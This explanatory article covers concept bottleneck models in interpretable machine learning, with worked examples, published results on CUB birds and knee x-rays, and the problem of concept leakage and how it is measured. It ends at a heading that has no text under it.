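# Deep concept reasoning: learning interpretable concepts without concept labels, and the problem of concept leakage

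## Concept bottleneck models and what they are meant to provide

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts concepts, which are properties a person can name and check, and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. For example, where an ordinary image classifier predicts "raven" directly from pixels, a concept bottleneck model first predicts "black wing", "black beak" and "large", and then uses these concepts to predict "raven". The design is part of explainable artificial intelligence, the branch of machine learning that tries to show people what a prediction is based on. It is attractive because a person can read the predicted concepts and correct any that are wrong.

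*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name, but the idea is older. Researchers were already using named attributes to recognise faces and animals in 2009, but networks that went directly from input to answer soon became more accurate. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), the early work was also held back by the need to label every training example with the concepts that hold for it. Koh and colleagues revived the approach with a simple way to convert almost any network. They resize one layer to have one unit per concept and add a training penalty that pushes each unit to match its concept.

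### How the two parts learn

Take a toy task with two species, crow and raven, and the three concepts above. Write x for the photograph, c for the true concept values (a list of zeros and ones) and y for the species. The concept encoder g maps the photograph to predicted concepts, and the label predictor f maps those predictions to the species:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The label predictor f never receives the photograph. Suppose the encoder is given a photograph of a raven and outputs 0.97 for "black wing", 0.95 for "black beak" and 0.10 for "large". Ravens and crows are both black, so only size separates them. Let f compute the probability of "raven" as σ(4 × large − 2), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result is 0.168, so the model predicts "crow". A person reading the concepts can see that the encoder got the bird's size wrong.

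Training uses a separate loss to measure the error of each step. The concept loss, L_C, compares predicted concepts with their annotations. For yes-or-no concepts, it is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. For "large" this is −ln 0.10 = 2.30, whereas a prediction of 0.90 would have given a loss of 0.11. The task loss, L_Y, is calculated the same way for the species, and here it is −ln 0.168 = 1.78. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the two losses.

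- Independent training fits g to the concept annotations and, separately, fits f to the true concepts. The two parts meet only at test time, when f has to work with predicted concepts for the first time.
- Sequential training fits g first, freezes it, and then fits f to the predictions of g, so that f can adapt to the encoder's habitual errors.
- Joint training fits both parts at once to a weighted sum of the losses. The weight λ sets how much the concepts count.

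At λ = 0 the joint model is an ordinary network with no concept training, and as λ grows without limit it approaches the sequential model. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for their bird experiments. At that weight, the mistake about the raven's size adds 0.023 to the total, compared with 1.78 for the mistake about its species, although a real bird model sums 112 such concept terms. Their test errors on 200 bird species were as follows.

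| Training | What it minimises | Species error | Average concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) for g; L_Y(f(c), y) for f | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c) for g; then L_Y(f(g(x)), y) for f | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) for both | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) for both | 17.5% | 9.3%, by a linear probe |

The linear probe in the last row is a simple classifier trained to recover the concepts from a finished network. Its error was almost three times that of the bottleneck models, which supports training on concepts from the start. The joint model comes closest to the standard network in predicting species because its concepts can depart from their annotations when that improves the final prediction.

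Concept bottlenecks do not always reduce accuracy. On knee x-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, the sequential and joint models had a slightly lower root mean square error than the standard network (0.418 against 0.441). Koh and colleagues also pasted birds onto backgrounds that matched the species in training, then shuffled the pairings at test time. The standard network's error rose to 62.7% and the joint model's to 48.2%. Many species share each concept, so a concept is less likely to become tied to one background.

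### Four ways to represent a concept

The encoder's output for "large" can reach the label predictor f in several forms. A hard concept is rounded first, so 0.10 becomes 0 and f receives only 0 or 1. A soft concept keeps its real value, commonly the probability, which here is 0.10. Many models instead pass on the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which turns 0.10 into −2.20 and has no upper or lower limit. Logits make training easier. When Koh and colleagues switched their joint bird model from logits to probabilities, its species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. Papers differ in how they use "hard" and "soft". *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses "hard" only for independently trained models with binary concepts and "soft" only for jointly trained models with probabilities.

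The fourth form is a concept embedding, a vector that stands for one concept. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced the best-known version. For every concept the network computes two vectors from the photograph, v⁺ for the case that the concept holds and v⁻ for the case that it does not. A scoring function reads both vectors and outputs a probability p that the concept holds. The model then mixes the two:

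v = p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

If v⁺ = (2, 0), v⁻ = (0, 1) and p = 0.10, the mixture is (0.2, 0.9). The model concatenates the mixtures of all the concepts and passes them to f, so k concepts with m numbers each make a bottleneck of k × m numbers. Training is joint and includes a step called RandInt, which randomly replaces a predicted probability with the true concept value (with probability 0.25 in the experiments) so that f learns to work with corrected concepts.

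The extra capacity helps most where the named concepts do not determine the answer. On a face-recognition task with six concepts and 256 classes, the embedding model of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues was about 5 percentage points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. On one synthetic task, it was up to 45 points more accurate than models with a single number per concept. They concluded that their model had removed the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Parisini and colleagues disagree and hold that these models favour accuracy over interpretability. Both v⁺ and v⁻ depend on the photograph, so even a vector that correctly stands for "large" can differ from one large bird to the next, and f can use the difference.

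### Interventions

An intervention replaces a predicted concept with its true value at test time and recomputes the answer. In the toy example, a birdwatcher changes "large" from 0.10 to 1. The label predictor then computes σ(4 − 2) = 0.88 for "raven", and the answer changes without retraining.

How a user intervenes on a concept depends on its representation. The user can overwrite a hard value or a probability directly, but cannot set a logit to certainty, because that would require an infinite value. Koh and colleagues instead used the 5th or 95th percentile of the logits seen in training, and suspected that this workaround partly explained why interventions helped less in those models. In a concept embedding model, the user sets p to 1, which replaces the mixture (0.2, 0.9) with the pure vector (2, 0).

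The obvious use is to let a person correct the model's concepts, which makes sense wherever the concepts are easier to judge than the answer, as wing colour is easier than species. On the knee x-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds the gain was also substantial but required correcting several randomly chosen groups of concepts. The true values came from the datasets' own annotations rather than from a birdwatcher or radiologist. Koh and colleagues therefore call the bird results optimistic, since real users make mistakes.

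Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, adds that an intervention can serve as a hint. A radiologist who knows of a bone spur can enter it before the model has processed the image, which nobody could do by editing pixels. Interventions also support what-if explanations, such as that the model would have answered "raven" had the bird been large. These explanations describe the model and may not hold in the world. In Koh and colleagues' example, swelling does not cause arthritis, but correcting the model's prediction of swelling can still improve its predicted arthritis grade because the two are correlated.

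Finally, interventions test whether a model uses its concepts to reach its answers. If it does, its accuracy should rise as a user supplies more true concept values. Espinosa Zarlenga lists this property, intervenability, with accurate answers and accurate concepts as the three criteria the field uses to judge its models. The other two do not guarantee intervenability, since a network could predict the concepts well and make little use of them.

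### When a set of concepts is enough

Whether a bottleneck must reduce accuracy depends on how much the concepts reveal about the answer, which mutual information measures. If a fair coin is tossed and hidden from you, your uncertainty about it is one bit, the amount that a single yes-or-no answer can remove. A friend who always reports the coin truthfully removes the whole bit, so the mutual information between report and coin is 1 bit. A friend who is right nine times in ten removes about 0.53 bits, and a report about some other coin removes none. In general, the mutual information I(A;B) is the average drop in uncertainty about A from learning B.

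The conditional form, I(Y;X|C), is how much X reduces the uncertainty about Y once C is known. We can extend the toy task to four equally common species: a crow, a raven, and two brown birds, one crow-sized and one raven-sized. Without any information, the uncertainty about the species is two bits. We assume that a clear photograph always identifies the species. The concepts "black" and "large" together also identify it, so the photograph adds no information and I(Y;X|C) = 0. If "large" is the only concept, one bit of uncertainty remains, which the photograph removes, so I(Y;X|C) = 1 bit.

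Espinosa Zarlenga defines a concept set C as complete when I(Y;X|C) is close to zero, meaning that the input X adds little information about the label Y once the concepts are known. The notion goes back to *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, in which Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) asked how far a set of concepts suffices to explain a given model's predictions, rather than the true labels. A bottleneck need not lose information about the label if its concept set is complete, but if the set is incomplete, even a perfect concept encoder leaves the label predictor without some of the information it needs. The model must then either accept lower accuracy or get the missing information through a route that doesn't correspond to any named concept, which is the root of concept leakage.

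### What annotation costs

Most of the evidence on these models comes from one collection of bird photographs, usually called CUB. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) presents 11,788 images of 200 species. Crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk described each image by answering 28 questions, such as the colour of the belly, and their answers fill in 312 binary attributes. In total, some 330,000 questions produced about 3.7 million concept annotations. At seven or eight seconds a question, this work takes roughly 700 hours, even though the dataset is small by current standards and the subject needs no specialist.

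The annotations were still noisy. Only one crowdworker annotated each image, and workers differed on details such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. They then dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species, which left 112 concepts. Most later work uses this version.

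The vote changed what the labels mean. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the voted labels agree with the original per-image annotations on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. The two often disagree because the body part is hidden or because males and females of a species differ in plumage. Voting also gives each species its own fixed list of concepts, so the list identifies the species and the concept set is complete by construction. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the true per-image annotations instead, the best one identified the species 37.5% of the time, far below the accuracies of 70% or more commonly reported for bottleneck models. They do not treat 37.5% as a ceiling, because the annotations contain errors and yes-or-no labels cannot record gradations visible in a photograph.

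Researchers also deliberately remove concepts to study the effect of an incomplete set. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a common variant of CUB that keeps a quarter of the concept groups, leaving 22 concepts in 7 groups. In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, an independently trained model reached 47.6% species accuracy with 22 concepts. Absolute figures on CUB need some caution because Caltech warns that the dataset's images overlap with ImageNet, on which many of the networks are pretrained, so the pretraining data may include some test images.

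Concept annotation can reduce the amount of training data a model needs. On the knee x-rays, a sequential model matched the standard network with only about a quarter of the data. But the concepts there came from radiologists, whose time is expensive, and somebody had to know in advance which concepts mattered. Language models can now do the labelling itself cheaply. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) puts annotation with GPT-4.1 at about two minutes and 14 US cents per concept, or roughly 39 dollars for the 278 concepts used on CUB. That helps only where a person or procedure can put the concepts into words and a general-purpose model can recognise them. Espinosa Zarlenga doubts that either condition holds for highly specialised tasks.

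This is why there is interest in learning concepts without labels. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes the trade-off. A model that learns its concepts from the task alone needs no annotators, but nobody controls what it learns, and people must work out afterwards what each concept means. One open question is whether what a model learns without labels can properly be called concepts. Another, which applies with or without labels, is whether the label predictor relies only on the concepts or also uses other information carried in their values. A model can achieve high species accuracy and concept accuracy and still leave both questions open.

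## What concept leakage is and how it gets past the bottleneck

Concept leakage occurs when a model's concept predictions carry information about the label, or about other concepts, that the true concept values do not. The label predictor still receives only concept predictions, as the design requires, but their exact numerical values carry this extra information.

For example, let c be the true value of a model's only concept, and let u be another binary fact that is visible in the input but not annotated. Each is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is "yes" only if both equal 1. The encoder outputs a different number for each of the four combinations of c and u, and the label predictor answers "yes" whenever that number is above 0.75.

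| c | u | Correct answer | Encoder output | Output rounded at 0.5 | Model's answer | Model's answer once an expert enters c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 0.9 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 | no | 0.6 | 1 | no | yes (wrong) |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0.4 | 0 | no | no |
| 0 | 0 | no | 0.1 | 0 | no | no |

Rounding the outputs at 0.5 recovers c every time, so concept accuracy is 100%. Someone who knew only c could answer correctly at most 75% of the time, because the answer is always "no" when c = 0 but is equally likely to be "yes" or "no" when c = 1. Yet the model is right in all four cases, because 0.9 and 0.6 both indicate that the concept holds, but which of the two the output takes also reveals u.

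Leakage can cause wrong answers when someone intervenes on a concept. For an input with c = 1 and u = 0, the encoder outputs 0.6 and the model correctly answers "no". An expert sees that the concept holds and replaces 0.6 with 1. Since 1 is above 0.75, the answer changes to "yes", which is wrong even though the expert made no mistake. If experts entered the true concept for every input, accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%.

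### An exact definition

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as I(y; ĉ | c), the information that the predicted concepts ĉ add about the answer y once the true concepts c are known. In the example, c = 0 leaves no uncertainty about the answer and c = 1 leaves one bit, for an average of half a bit. The encoder's output removes all of this uncertainty, so the leakage is 0.5 bits. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead measures leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor from true concepts, which is 25 percentage points here. This definition exempts models with a side channel, a deliberate path around the concepts, because they can legitimately exceed that predictor's accuracy.

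Parisini and colleagues distinguish task leakage (surplus information about the answer) from inter-concept leakage (surplus information about other concepts). If u were a named concept with its own output in the toy model, the first concept's output would show both kinds of leakage. Inter-concept leakage can help a model by providing a backup when the encoder gets a concept wrong.

They illustrate both with a synthetic task in which the answer is "yes" if either of two concepts holds. In a hard model, the outputs for the first concept clustered near 0 and 1, with a group of uncertain cases near 0.5. In a soft model trained jointly with a concept weight λ of 1, the outputs also separated according to the second concept and the answer. At λ = 0.01, their distribution resembled the answer more than the concept. The hard model and the soft model with λ = 1 still had essentially the same concept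 accuracy, because rounding at 0.5 hides the difference.

### Why joint training encourages leakage

A jointly trained model would learn to do this because the leak lowers its total training loss. An encoder that always outputs exactly c has a concept loss of zero, whereas the outputs in the table have an average concept loss of 0.31. But a label predictor that receives only c cannot get its average task loss below 0.35, and one that receives the leaky outputs can get close to zero. At λ = 0.01, the concept loss weight that Koh and colleagues used for birds, the leak therefore adds 0.003 to the total loss and subtracts almost 0.35. It would lower the total loss even at λ = 1. A smaller gap between the outputs would add even less concept loss, and a label predictor with a sharp enough threshold could still separate 0.99 from 0.97.

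Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by training models on the knee x-rays with only one of the ten clinical concepts at a time. A single concept should not be enough to grade arthritis well. They compared each model with a "concept oracle", a predictor that receives the true value of the same concept.

| Model | Error with one concept (range over ten) | Error with all ten concepts |
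|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle with true concepts | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The errors are root mean square errors on the arthritis grade. The joint model did almost as well with its best single concept as with all ten, so most of the information it passed through that one number cannot have been the concept. The sequential models' error was equal to or below the oracle's for all ten concepts, which is a small sign that joint training is not the only cause of leakage, although Margeloiu and colleagues considered the sequential models close to the oracle.

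Parisini and colleagues later varied the conditions one at a time. Increasing the weight on the concept loss reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and logits leaked more than probabilities. Removing concepts from the annotated set increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear label predictor when the true rule was not linear increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons, because the encoder then had to compute part of the rule.

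Concept embeddings let much more information through, because training checks only each concept's probability, not its vector. Parisini and colleagues found that the vectors clustered by the answer. They cite an earlier result in which removing up to 90% of the bird concepts barely changed how accurately an embedding model identified species. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also argues that these richer representations tend to amplify leakage.

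### Leakage without joint training

Joint training is not the whole explanation for leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage also occurs in sequential training, where the encoder never receives any signal about the answer. They trained models to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as odd or even. The only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and they removed every 4 and 5 from both the training and the test images.

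Both concepts were therefore false for every image, and the encoder could meet its training objective by always outputting values near zero. Half the remaining digits were even, so the concepts should have been useless and the label predictor should have been 50% accurate, but it reached 69%.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) repeated the test in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* with a different label predictor, which predicts from the labels of the three training examples with the nearest concept values. It scored 67.3% with soft concepts and 50.5% with hard ones. With the missing digits restored, perfect concepts would allow about 60% accuracy, because they determine parity for two of the ten digits and leave it at chance for the other eight. The hard model scored 59.6% and the soft model 64.2%.

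An encoder decides whether a concept holds by drawing a boundary through the space of possible inputs, and the probability it outputs depends on how far an input lies from that boundary. Two inputs on the same side have the same concept value but usually get different probabilities because their distances differ. If distance is related to the answer, the label predictor can use these differences in probability.

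Lockhart and colleagues built a two-dimensional example in which this is easy to see. The data form four clusters, and the concept is whether a point lies above a horizontal line. An encoder that scores each point by its height and converts the score to a probability with σ gives the following values at the cluster centres.

| Height of cluster | Concept | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
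| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

Each concept value occurs equally often with both answers, so the true concept is useless for predicting the answer. But the four probabilities are all different, so a label predictor can learn which answer goes with each. In the experiment, soft concepts gave 85.6% accuracy and hard ones 49.5%. This encoder was trained only to learn the concept, so its training did not reward leakage.

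Something similar happened with the digits. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the first principal component of the images, the direction along which they vary most, predicts parity with 86% accuracy on its own. The "is a 4" output had a correlation of −0.72 with that component, and the "is a 5" output had a correlation of −0.67. The two outputs therefore kept rough information about how the images varied, even though no image showed a 4 or a 5.

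How much information leaks through the bottleneck depends on technical choices unrelated to the concepts. In another synthetic task from Mahinpei and colleagues, the true concepts gave 74.5% task accuracy and the original features gave 99.3%. Predicted concepts gave 95.9% when the encoder's outputs were unrestricted, but 89.5% when a sigmoid limited them to between 0 and 1. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of a soft bottleneck is a poor measure of how relevant its concepts are to the task.

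### Missing concepts and spare units

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what happens when an important concept is missing. They generated three independent random numbers and defined one concept for each (whether the number is positive). The task was to predict whether at least two of the three were positive. They gave the model seven features computed from the numbers and trained it jointly, with annotations for only two of the concepts.

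They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network given the true values of the two annotated concepts reached 0.875. Its accuracy was 75%, the theoretical limit, because the two concepts agree half the time and then determine the answer, while the rest of the time both answers are equally likely. (The paper's appendix mistakenly gives the limit as 83%.) The bottleneck model reached an AUC of 0.999. Each of its two concept outputs predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three concepts were independent and the AUC should have been 0.5.

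They tried the obvious remedy of adding a third, unlabelled unit to the bottleneck, hoping it would capture the missing concept and keep it out of the other two. The unit did not do this reliably. Its AUC for the missing concept averaged 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 between runs, and the two labelled outputs still predicted that concept with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. Even a model with annotations for all three concepts was impure, since each output also predicted the other concepts with an AUC of about 0.65.

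They then tried concept whitening, a method that removes the correlations between a network's internal dimensions and rotates them so that each concept lines up with one dimension. The task was to decide whether a digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4, with "is a 1" and "is a 2" as the aligned concepts and "is a 3" left out. A separate network could still recover any of the three concepts from any single dimension with over 95% accuracy. Uncorrelated dimensions can still be dependent, and each dimension was a small grid of values, while the usual purity checks use only a summary of that grid. This result comes from one selected run, because in most runs the method failed to align both concepts.

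### Random concepts

Mahinpei and colleagues repeated the test with meaningless concepts, to rule out the possibility that "is a 4" leaks information about parity because the two are related in meaning. They defined each concept as lying on one side of a random flat boundary through the space of images. The task was again parity, using the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and a network working directly from the pixels scored 99%. The figures below are averages over ten runs.

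| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Soft values did better in every row, and their advantage grew from 3 to 14 percentage points. With enough random concepts, the soft values came close to describing the whole image. These figures contradict Sinha and Zhang's survey, which reports that hard concepts leak more.

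Accuracy with the hard values also rose well above chance, and researchers disagree about whether to call this leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues do, and *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also treats irrelevant hard concepts as a way for unintended information to reach the label predictor. Parisini and colleagues hold that independently trained hard models by definition cannot leak. The disagreement is mostly about terminology. A correctly rounded output contains the same information as the true concept, so it has no surplus information under Makonnen and colleagues' definition. But ten yes-or-no values have 1,024 possible combinations, enough to sort images quite finely even if no single concept means anything. Rounding is still an important remedy for leakage through soft values, but high accuracy with hard concepts does not prove that the concepts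 are meaningful.

### What leakage is easy to confuse with

A soft value may differ from 0 or 1 because the encoder is unsure. If a bird's wing is in shadow, 0.5 may be the right probability for "black wing", and the label predictor could reasonably use that uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset where this uncertainty is useful, because the concept was ambiguous in every input with one label and clear in every input with the other. Hard concepts gave 51.9% accuracy. They then ran the encoder repeatedly with random parts switched off, rounded each result and averaged them. The average measures uncertainty without recording distance directly, and using it raised accuracy to 95.2%. On the four clusters described earlier, where the concept was never in doubt, the same procedure gave 49.7%, which is chance.

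One can distinguish leakage from real uncertainty by checking how often the concept holds among inputs that receive the same value. If 0.6 is a calibrated probability, the concept holds for about 60% of the inputs that receive it. In the hidden-bit example it holds for all of them, so 0.6 is not calibrated. The formula I(y; ĉ | c) does not distinguish the two cases, since real uncertainty can also add information about the answer.

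Concepts may also predict each other because they occur together in the world. Most birds with black wings may have black beaks, and an encoder that reflects this is not leaking. Parisini and colleagues therefore subtract the information that the true concepts share and count only the excess as leakage. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such an excess in models trained on pictures of three-card poker hands, with the individual cards as concepts. In one version there were only six possible hands, and the six of diamonds appeared only in the flush. If the four of clubs is absent, four hands remain possible, so its true value is a weak clue to the six of diamonds. Yet the model's output for the four of clubs predicted the six of diamonds accurately.

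Finally, an encoder may predict a concept from the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues examined this with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three saliency methods they tried. The independent model had the same fault as the joint one, so species information cannot have caused it during training. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that saliency methods may be poorly suited to these models.

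In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) altered the images instead of relying on saliency maps. They call a model local if it predicts each concept only from the part of the input that determines it. On the bird photographs, covering the relevant body part changed the concept prediction by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. The encoder could predict a tail's colour with the tail blacked out, apparently by inferring it from the body or head. The gap was larger on photographs of everyday objects, with a change of 0.144 for relevant regions and 0.095 for unrelated ones.

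They also made simple images of triangles and squares in which the shape at one position gave no clue to the shape at another. Covering a shape changed the prediction for that shape by 0.50, while covering a different shape changed it by only 0.05, so the encoder mostly used the right region. But when they searched for the most damaging changes outside that region, they could move the predictions of seven-layer encoders by more than 0.9 out of a possible 1. This test is harsh because it allows images that no camera would produce. Adding a side channel, which other researchers have used against leakage, did not change this sensitivity in the deeper encoders, which supports treating it and leakage as separate problems.

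Raman and colleagues explain the bird result with a theorem about correlated concepts. Suppose s facts about other concepts each determine the target concept with probability at least 1 − α, and each fact holds with probability at least β. Then some predictor that never uses the target concept's own region has an error of at most α + (1 − β)^s, where the second term treats the facts as independent. With α = 0.02, β = 0.3 and ten such facts, the bound is about 5%. An encoder can therefore predict a concept accurately without using its region when the dataset has strong correlations.

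Furby and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When cards appeared in many combinations and every label was accurate, between 70% and 80% of the positive saliency for most concepts fell on the right card, compared with 30% to 40% for a network without concept training. When the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, the model could not learn to tell them apart. The majority vote gave the bird data both fixed combinations and inaccurate labels. On chest x-rays, whose labels were noisier than those of the cards, less than 40% of the saliency fell inside the areas radiologists had outlined.

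### Whether leakage makes explanations misleading

The usual argument against leakage is that the concept values contain information their names do not cover, and that the label predictor uses it. As a result, reading the concepts gives a person a wrong idea of why the model gave its answer, and correcting them produces a wrong result.

The experiments above support the claim that soft concepts carry extra information, whatever the training method. Whether the label predictor uses that information depends on training. A model that beats the best accuracy possible from its true concepts must be using it. An independently trained label predictor, however, was trained only on true concept values of 0 and 1, so it could not learn how 0.6 differs in meaning from 0.9. In the single-concept test of Margeloiu and colleagues, the independent models performed about as well as the oracle.

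The evidence on what wrong conclusions readers would draw is more mixed. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from "increased tremor". If the tremor output leaks, it may predict the disease well even in data where tremor itself does not. In their whitening experiment, two equally important concepts received weights of 0.874 and 0.056. Margeloiu and colleagues compared the concept weights of bird models with those of the oracle. The agreement, measured by R² (where 1 is perfect), was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one.

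Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species in a leaky model and an independent one. When the leaky model's training had prepared it for interventions, the two models shared 4.31 of the five inputs on average, close to the 4.45 shared by two independent models. Without this preparation, they shared only 2.01. So leakage can distort how important concepts appear, but it does not always do so. None of these studies showed the explanations to people, so we don't know how often leakage would mislead a reader.

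Leakage's effect on corrections is easier to measure. Parisini and colleagues trained pairs of models with almost identical concept and task accuracy, then gave each model the true value of every concept. In one pair, trained on images of simple three-dimensional shapes, both models had perfect concept and task accuracy. When given the true concepts, one model was as accurate as a label predictor trained directly on those concepts, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), which covers six kinds of model and three image datasets, similarly concludes that leakage harms a model's ability to use concepts far more than its ability to detect them.

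According to Parisini and colleagues, a fall in accuracy after correcting concepts to their true values always indicates leakage, but a rise does not rule it out. For example, embedding models are trained with interventions, and on the birds dataset and one synthetic dataset, the vector matching a concept's true value also carried more information about the answer than the other vector did. Selecting that vector can therefore improve the answer for reasons unrelated to the concept's meaning. The researchers did not find this effect on three other datasets.

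They also give a clinical example of leakage, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. It uses concepts such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in its value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly erase those signs, and the recommendation could change for a reason unrelated to the grade.

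## How leakage is measured

High concept accuracy does not rule out leakage, so researchers have proposed several leakage scores. All of them compare a model's predicted concepts with the true ones, which requires test data with concept annotations. The scores define surplus information differently, so a model can score zero on one and high on another.

### Accuracy above the ceiling

The simplest measure is the accuracy surplus from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, which compares a model with the best possible predictor from true concepts:

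Λ = max(ACC_model − ACC_optimal, 0)

In the hidden-bit example, where one concept's output also reveals an unannotated fact u, the surplus was 25 percentage points. Outside synthetic data, the best possible accuracy is unknown, so one has to train a classifier on the true concepts and use its accuracy as the ceiling. If that classifier is too simple for the task, the ceiling is too low and a model without leakage appears to leak.

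The measure cannot detect leakage in a model that does not exceed the ceiling. Parisini and colleagues found that a classifier given all 112 true bird concepts identifies the species every time, so no model can show a surplus. The surplus is also zero for both of their models of three-dimensional shapes, although one fell 67 points below the ceiling when given the true concepts.

### Information scores for single concepts

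Parisini and colleagues measure information instead of accuracy, one concept at a time. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) is how much more the predicted concept reveals about the answer than the true concept does, as a share of the total uncertainty about the answer, H(y):

CTL_i = max(0, (I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)) / H(y))

In the hidden-bit example, the answer is "yes" a quarter of the time, so H(y) is 0.81 bits. Knowing c leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average, so I(c; y) = 0.31 bits. The encoder's output determines the answer, so I(ĉ; y) = 0.81 bits. The difference is 0.5 bits, and dividing it by H(y) gives a CTL of 0.62. A negative difference means the encoder learned the concept badly, and the formula sets it to zero. A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts.

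The interconcept leakage score (ICL) applies the same idea to two different concepts, i and j:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i) H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i) H(c_j)))

The second term is the dependence between the true concepts, which does not count as leakage. A model's overall ICL is the average over all pairs of different concepts. One 2026 paper prints the condition for inter-concept leakage as I(ĉ_i; c_i) > I(c_i; c_i), with the same concept on both sides. This can never hold, because nothing can contain more information about a concept than its true value does.

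Predicted concepts are real numbers that rarely repeat, so one cannot estimate these quantities by counting how often each value occurs. Parisini and colleagues instead use the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger estimator. For each test example, it finds the distance to the third-nearest neighbour in the combined space of the two variables, then counts how many examples lie within that distance on each variable alone. Low counts mean that the variables are closely related.

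Dividing by entropy keeps both scores between 0 and 1 when the variables have finitely many values. But the entropy of a real-valued output depends on its scale, so ICL values for logits and for probabilities are harder to compare than one would expect from the formula. Parisini and colleagues conclude that one model leaks more than another only if both of its scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about equal. They draw no conclusion when one score is higher and the other is lower.

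### Information from all the concepts together

The conditional measure of Makonnen and colleagues, introduced earlier, treats the concepts as a group. It equals the difference between two entropies:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Leakage is estimated with two classifiers, one that predicts the answer from the true concepts and one that also receives the predicted concepts. Each classifier's average test loss estimates the entropy of the answer given that classifier's inputs. This works only if the classifiers' confidence matches their accuracy, so their outputs are first rescaled to correct overconfidence.

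To test the measure, Makonnen and colleagues built data in which they could control the leakage. Some input features determined the true concepts, while others influenced both the answer and the "predicted" concepts. The researchers computed these predicted concepts with a formula instead of training a model. Moving features from the second group to the first should reduce leakage, and the estimate fell in nearly every configuration. The test did not check whether the estimated number of bits was correct.

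The choice of classifier made a large difference. XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, was the most reliable. Random forests often produced negative estimates. The true quantity cannot be negative, but the estimate can be, because each of the two losses has its own error. In a preliminary test on jointly trained models, the estimate fell as the concept weight λ rose, as expected.

Makonnen and colleagues also suggest dividing the result by I(y; x | c), the most information about the answer that the input could add to the true concepts. In the hidden-bit example, both quantities are 0.5 bits, so the ratio is 1 and the model leaks all the available information. But if the concept set is complete, the true concepts leave no uncertainty about the answer, and the measure is zero for every model.

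### Impurity scores

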